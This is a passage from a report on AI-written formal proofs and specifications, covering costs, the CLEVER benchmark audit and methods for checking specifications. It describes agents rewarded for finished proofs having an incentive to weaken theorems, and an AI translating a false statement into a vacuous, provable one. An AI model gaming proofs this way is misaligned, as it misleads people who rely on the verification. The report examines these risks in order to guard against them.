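| Move borrow checker, with Claude | 39,000 lines | 27 working days | Ideas for the harder proofs |
| CryptoProver on curve25519-dalek | – | 11.4 hours, $467 | Specifications of the public functions, and a trusted library of basic facts |
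| AlphaProof Code | about 6.5 million lines | 4 weeks | Guidance on the specification, and its approval |
| Anthropic and Theorem | about 180 million lines | – | Processor and Linux models, and existing harnesses |

The agents saved less work than the proof lengths suggest. At the rate of seL4's developers, about 18,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would take 10,000 person-years. But nobody would write such a long proof by hand. People look for a shorter argument to save time, whereas an agent can work through thousands of similar cases.

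Sergey's project produced 39,000 lines in 27 days, about 18 times the seL4 team's rate. However, the same work was estimated to take five to six months without AI, so using AI was only four or five times as fast. Claude repaired proofs, repeated patterns and handled routine cases, but a person devised the new proof strategies, and the reasoning about function calls took two days.

The comparison for curve25519-dalek is more direct because people and AI verified the same library. The library's original developers needed three people for five months, or 15 person-months. At $10,000 per person-month, their work would have cost $150,000, about 320 times as much as CryptoProver's $467. The real saving was probably smaller, because CryptoProver started with the specifications of the public functions and a trusted library of mathematical facts, and the developers presumably spent part of their five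 months on work of that kind. CryptoProver wrote the specifications of the internal functions itself. It also verified a widely used implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that nobody had verified before.

The amount of computing is still a concern for the largest project. Lim and colleagues say that, among other things, the number of tokens per proof has to fall before such proofs become routine. They also suggest reusing proofs when several libraries contain the same code.

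### Extracting a program or proving an existing one

Easily produced proofs about existing software weaken the case for extraction, because engineers can verify a program without rewriting it in a proof assistant, and so keep code that is already fast and that other software uses. For the zlib format, the lean-zip agents had to write a new library, while Claude proved that the implementation already in the Linux kernel follows the standard, which is a stronger property than the one proved for lean-zip.

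A proof about machine code also has a smaller trusted base in some respects, because it does not depend on extraction or the compiler and it covers any runtime code in the executable. A proof that lean-zip's executable never crashes would have had to deal with the faulty memory function. Leip adds that machine code is simpler to model than source code. A processor's manual usually defines exactly what an instruction does, while the C standard leaves many cases undefined. But users have to trust the models of the processor and the operating system.

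Proofs about existing machine code are much longer, however. According to OpenNET, the Anthropic proofs take about 600,000 lines for an executable of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. CompCert is about 100,000 lines in total, including a proof of a far stronger property than not crashing. Part of the difference is that people wrote CompCert's proofs and kept them short. But CompCert's developers also chose their data structures and divided the compiler into passes to make the proofs manageable, which an agent given a finished executable cannot do.

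A program written in Lean or Rocq has much of what the no-crash theorems establish with little or no extra proof. It normally cannot write past the end of an array, and the proof assistant usually requires its functions to terminate. This is consistent with the tests of lean-zip, which found no memory faults in the library's own code. Because these basic properties needed so little proof, the agents could spend their effort on proving that the library returns the right data.

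Proofs are probably also easier to maintain when the code was built for proof. A theorem about an executable applies to one sequence of instructions, so a new compiler version or a small change to the source requires a new proof. lean-zip's theorem is about Lean functions and remains true when Lean's compiler changes, although users then have to trust the new compiler. This advantage will shrink if agents can easily repair the proof for a new executable, but none of the three projects has published figures for repeated updates.

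Developers still often design new software so that it can be proved correct. Anthropic wrote its Python interpreter in Rust with a verifier instead of proving an existing interpreter's machine code. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar choice for new algorithms in the company's cryptographic library. Microsoft's researchers turn the published standard into a formal specification, translate the Rust code into Lean with Aeneas, and use AI agents to help prove that the code matches the specification.

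A researcher at zkSecurity avoids relying on a compiler by having agents write RISC-V assembly directly, instead of C or Rust, and prove it correct in Lean. The programs run on virtual machines that produce cryptographic evidence of what the programs computed. If a program goes wrong, outsiders see only encoded numbers and may never find out why, so it is worth removing as many sources of error as possible beforehand. The idea comes from a 2013 paper on using Coq as an assembler, and the researcher tried it only after agents became able to do the proofs.

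For a small new component such as a runtime monitor, these results support writing the program with its proof in mind. There is no existing code to preserve, so developers can choose a design that keeps the proof short. Proofs about machine code are more useful for the software around the monitor, such as network code and file readers, which engineers are unlikely to rewrite.

It could also be possible to prove that the software that runs a neural network never crashes, because it is ordinary code that multiplies and adds numbers. Such a proof could show that a pedestrian detector returns an answer for every camera image up to a certain size, but the answer could still be wrong.

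## Wrong and incomplete specifications

A specification can look complete and still leave something out. The proof is then correct, but the program may be wrong.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

One might specify a sorting function by requiring its output to be in order:

```
for all positions i < j:  output[i] <= output[j]
```

If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns the empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. The theorem "for every list there is a list in order" has a one-line proof that picks the empty list every time. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, and extraction would turn it into a program that discards its input.

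If a sorting specification only requires the output to be in order and as long as the input, a function that returns a list of zeros satisfies it. Requiring the output to contain the same values instead of having the same length rules out the zeros, but still lets the function turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification must require the output to be an ordered rearrangement of the input, so that every number occurs equally often in both.

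A specification can also be too strict. If a sorting specification required each element to be strictly smaller than the next, no function could satisfy it for the list 2, 2. Engineers usually discover such mistakes because the proof fails. Excessive assumptions about the input are more dangerous because they make the proof easier. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI that translated a deliberately false statement into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated statement covers no cases and can be proved.

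Some specifications are incomplete on purpose. For example, the condition that a car must not drive into the car in front allows the car to stay parked. This is harmless in a monitor's specification, because the network drives the car. But if an engineer extracted a whole controller from the same condition, the controller might never move the car.

### The CLEVER audit

Published specifications contain such mistakes too. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks in Lean, each with an English description and a reference specification written by people. An AI system writes its own specification from the description without seeing the reference, then tries to prove the two specifications equivalent. Next, it writes a program and tries to prove that the program meets the reference specification.

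In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave these tasks to three AI systems: Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and Kimi K2.5 in OpenHands. A system could also report that a task was impossible, but had to support this with an argument or a counterexample.

The audit found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 tasks. The CLEVER team reviewed every finding, accepted them all and is correcting the benchmark. Four tasks were impossible for other reasons, including one that required a proof of the Collatz conjecture. In 13 more, the description allowed a reasonable reading that differed from the reference.

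| Entry | Mistake in the reference | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The condition holds automatically for an empty output | A program may return nothing |
| 105 | No condition on how often each number occurs | A program may drop duplicates |
| 89 | Letters shift in the wrong direction | A program has to decrypt instead of encrypt |
| 94 | An inequality is the wrong way round | A program has to pick the smallest prime instead of the largest |
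| 49 | "And" in place of "if … then" | No program can meet it |

In 48 of the 80 references, the mistake came from a pitfall in writing Lean. Entry 49, about remainders, is typical. It requires that the divisor p is positive *and* the result is correct, which is false for p = 0 whatever the program returns. The intended requirement was that *if* p is positive, *then* the result is correct. Fifteen references had a mistake of this type, and missing parentheses changed the meaning of another 12.

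Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed references. Among the others, Claude still proved a program correct for 34 tasks, GPT-5.4 for 33 and Kimi for 24. Flaws that weakened the specification were the most likely to go unnoticed. Claude completed the proof in 13 of the 17 tasks with such flaws, compared with 21 of the 64 tasks with other flaws.

The systems' own specifications were much better. Over several runs, Claude produced at least one valid specification for 98.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 for 93.2% and Kimi for 87.0%. For 96.2% of the tasks that were possible, Claude also wrote a program and proved that it met Claude's own valid specification. However, "valid" here means that the AI later compared its specification with the reference and judged it a reasonable reading of the task. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work systematically, but the CLEVER team confirmed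 only the flaws in the benchmark. The 98.8% is therefore less certain than the 80 mistakes found in the benchmark.

### Why proving equivalence is a poor test

CLEVER's official scoring credited Claude with only 67 correct specifications, because it required a proof of equivalence to the reference. If P is one specification and Q the other, the theorem to prove is:

```
∀ f, (∀ x, P f x) ↔ (∀ x, Q f x)
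```

In words, any program f that meets P on every input also meets Q on every input, and vice versa.

Two specifications cannot be proved equivalent if they are different but equally defensible readings of the description. In one task, the reference specification accepted any answer for very short lists, whereas the AI's required the answer "false". In another, the AI's specification required the output to keep the order of the input and the reference did not. Sosso and colleagues tried to address this by asking Claude for every reasonable reading of 105 tasks. Of the 290 specifications it wrote, only 15 were equivalent to the reference.

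The theorem can also be true of two specifications that no function can meet. Suppose one requires a strictly increasing rearrangement of the input, and the other a rearrangement longer than the input. No function can meet either on every input, so both sides of the ↔ are false for every f and the equivalence is true. Claude proved two such equivalences in the audit. Comparing the specifications on each input and output separately would avoid the problem, because the output 1, 2, 3 for the input 3, 1, 2 meets the first specification but not the second. Another solution is to require, for each specification, a program that provably meets it.

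### What a proof checker cannot answer

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed four questions about AI-written Lean proofs in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean now has a command that rechecks a project with several kernels. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. These kernels can check the proof, but not whether the theorem is the one its author intended.

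Buzzard illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who knows Lean and mathematics would notice this mistake in a one-line statement, but many statements are far longer once their definitions are included. The company Axiom recently announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and understanding its statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right.

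That argument is reasonable for a classification, because a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. It is a bad argument for software, because leaving out a requirement makes the theorem easier to prove.

The description of a proof can also overstate what the code proves. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 theorems. Buzzard counts about 38 of these where the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a similar check of 26 Lean files behind that website's own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

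Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a different problem in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*: OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not follow the written proof, so it can't confirm the written argument. This matters less for software, where users rely on the theorem rather than on a written argument for it.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Alperen Keles (2026) argues that people can leave proofs to the machine, but that definitions, models of the system and the provers themselves need outside review. Anyone can check the report from a test that finds a bug, but a proof makes a claim about all cases, and one wrong definition can invalidate it. People used to trust projects such as CompCert and seL4 because experts had reviewed and built on them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" a thousandfold, far more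 than those experts can review.

Keles wants developers to name the properties they proved instead of calling software "verified". He also thinks that software close to its users, such as an interface, has no single definition of correctness. The same is true of recognising pedestrians.

### Ways to check a specification

A successful proof is weak evidence that an AI-written specification is good. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write specifications and proofs for Rust programs. Only 42.3% of the results that the verifier accepted passed three further checks, which tested whether the specification was non-trivial, gave the right answers on examples, and was provably equivalent to a reference.

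**Testing on examples** means checking whether the specification accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones. For sorting, it should accept 1, 2, 3 as the output for 3, 1, 2, and reject the empty list. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 581 competition problems by turning each AI-written specification into a program that accepts or rejects results. Many of the test cases came from competitors who had tried to break each other's solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% of the specifications right. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77% when the tests contained only cases to accept, but 58% once they included cases to reject. A tester who supplies only examples of correct behaviour would therefore miss many weak specifications.

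Even good examples cover only some inputs. Of the specifications that passed Wang and colleagues' example tests, only 63.2% were proved equivalent to the reference. Some of the rest may still be right, since a failed proof doesn't show that two specifications differ.

**Trying to refute the specification** means looking for a wrong output that it allows, or an input for which it allows no output. A prover can also try to show that the assumptions are never true or that the condition on the output is always true. Sosso and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested CLEVER's specifications on generated inputs and flagged 18 tasks. The AI systems they used found many more flaws, usually with a concrete counterexample. But GPT-5.4 also reported flaws in eight references that the audit considered sound, so someone has to check the reported flaws.

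**Mutating the program** means making small changes to a proved program and running the verifier again. If a changed program still passes, the specification may be too weak to tell it from the original. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automates this for Dafny. In one example, a program returns the elements two arrays have in common. Its specification requires everything in the result to be in both arrays, but doesn't require every common element to be in the result. Deleting the lines that add elements to the result made the program always return an empty list, and Dafny still accepted it.

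They found five weak specifications, or one for every 241 lines, by examining 284 changed programs that had passed, from 24 files. This took one person eight hours. Of the 284 changes, 157 were false alarms because they made no difference to what the program did. The method can also miss weaknesses, since a changed program may fail only because its old loop invariants no longer fit. DeepMind used the same idea with real mistakes when it tested its Signal specification by restoring two old bugs.

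Writing the specification twice, independently, and comparing the versions exposed most of the mistakes in CLEVER. The median cost with Claude was only $0.25 for a writing task and $1.17 for a proving task. A disagreement doesn't reveal which version is wrong, and the official one isn't inherently more trustworthy. Wang and colleagues identified 61 suspicious reference specifications in their own benchmark, and reviewers judged 36 of them probably defective. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

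Independent authors can also make the same mistake. In three cases, GPT-5.4 or Kimi wrote a specification with the same error as the reference. Examples exposed one of these errors in a later run, which is a good reason to combine the two methods.

**Human reading** is the only way to settle which of several reasonable interpretations someone intends. Fedorin (2026) argues in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that a better programming language can't settle whether a specification suits its purpose, because that depends on the world outside the program. But human readers make mistakes too. People wrote the CLEVER references, and half of them were wrong. A reader easily sees the intended meaning and overlooks a missing parenthesis. Reading works best when the specification is short and uses definitions from a well-reviewed library, and when the reader has the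 results of the other checks.

### Whether AI should write specifications for safety-critical systems

The CLEVER audit is the best argument for letting AI do this work. The AI systems made fewer mistakes than the people who wrote the references, and found mistakes those people had missed. They can also write several versions for a few dollars and look for counterexamples to each.

A model that can solve a programming problem may still specify it incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, and found that it could write a working program for 153 of them. When it judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that tests had shown to be wrong.

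Seeing a faulty program can also lead an AI to write a wrong specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, had models write specifications from an English requirement and a C program that might or might not meet it. A correct specification should have made verification fail for all 903 faulty programs, but some passed because the specification was too weak to expose the bug or described what the faulty program did. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve this. Program extraction avoids copying a program's faults into the specification, because the specification comes before the program.

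Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem. Developers can prevent this by locking the specification before the proof search starts, as EasyProver and AlphaProof Code do, and by having a different system write it.

On this evidence, AI should draft specifications for safety-critical systems and look for flaws in them, but an engineer who understands the hazard should approve the final version. This is quick for a small monitor such as the cruise-control one, whose condition is a single inequality with a few assumptions about brakes and sensors. An engineer can read and test it in a day. Careful reading is much harder for a specification of many thousands of lines, and no study has yet shown that AI review can replace it. Most of the studies here used short programming exercises, and Agarwal and colleagues left out problems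 with floating-point input or output, so their success rates are weak evidence of whether an AI would account for brakes working less well on a wet road.
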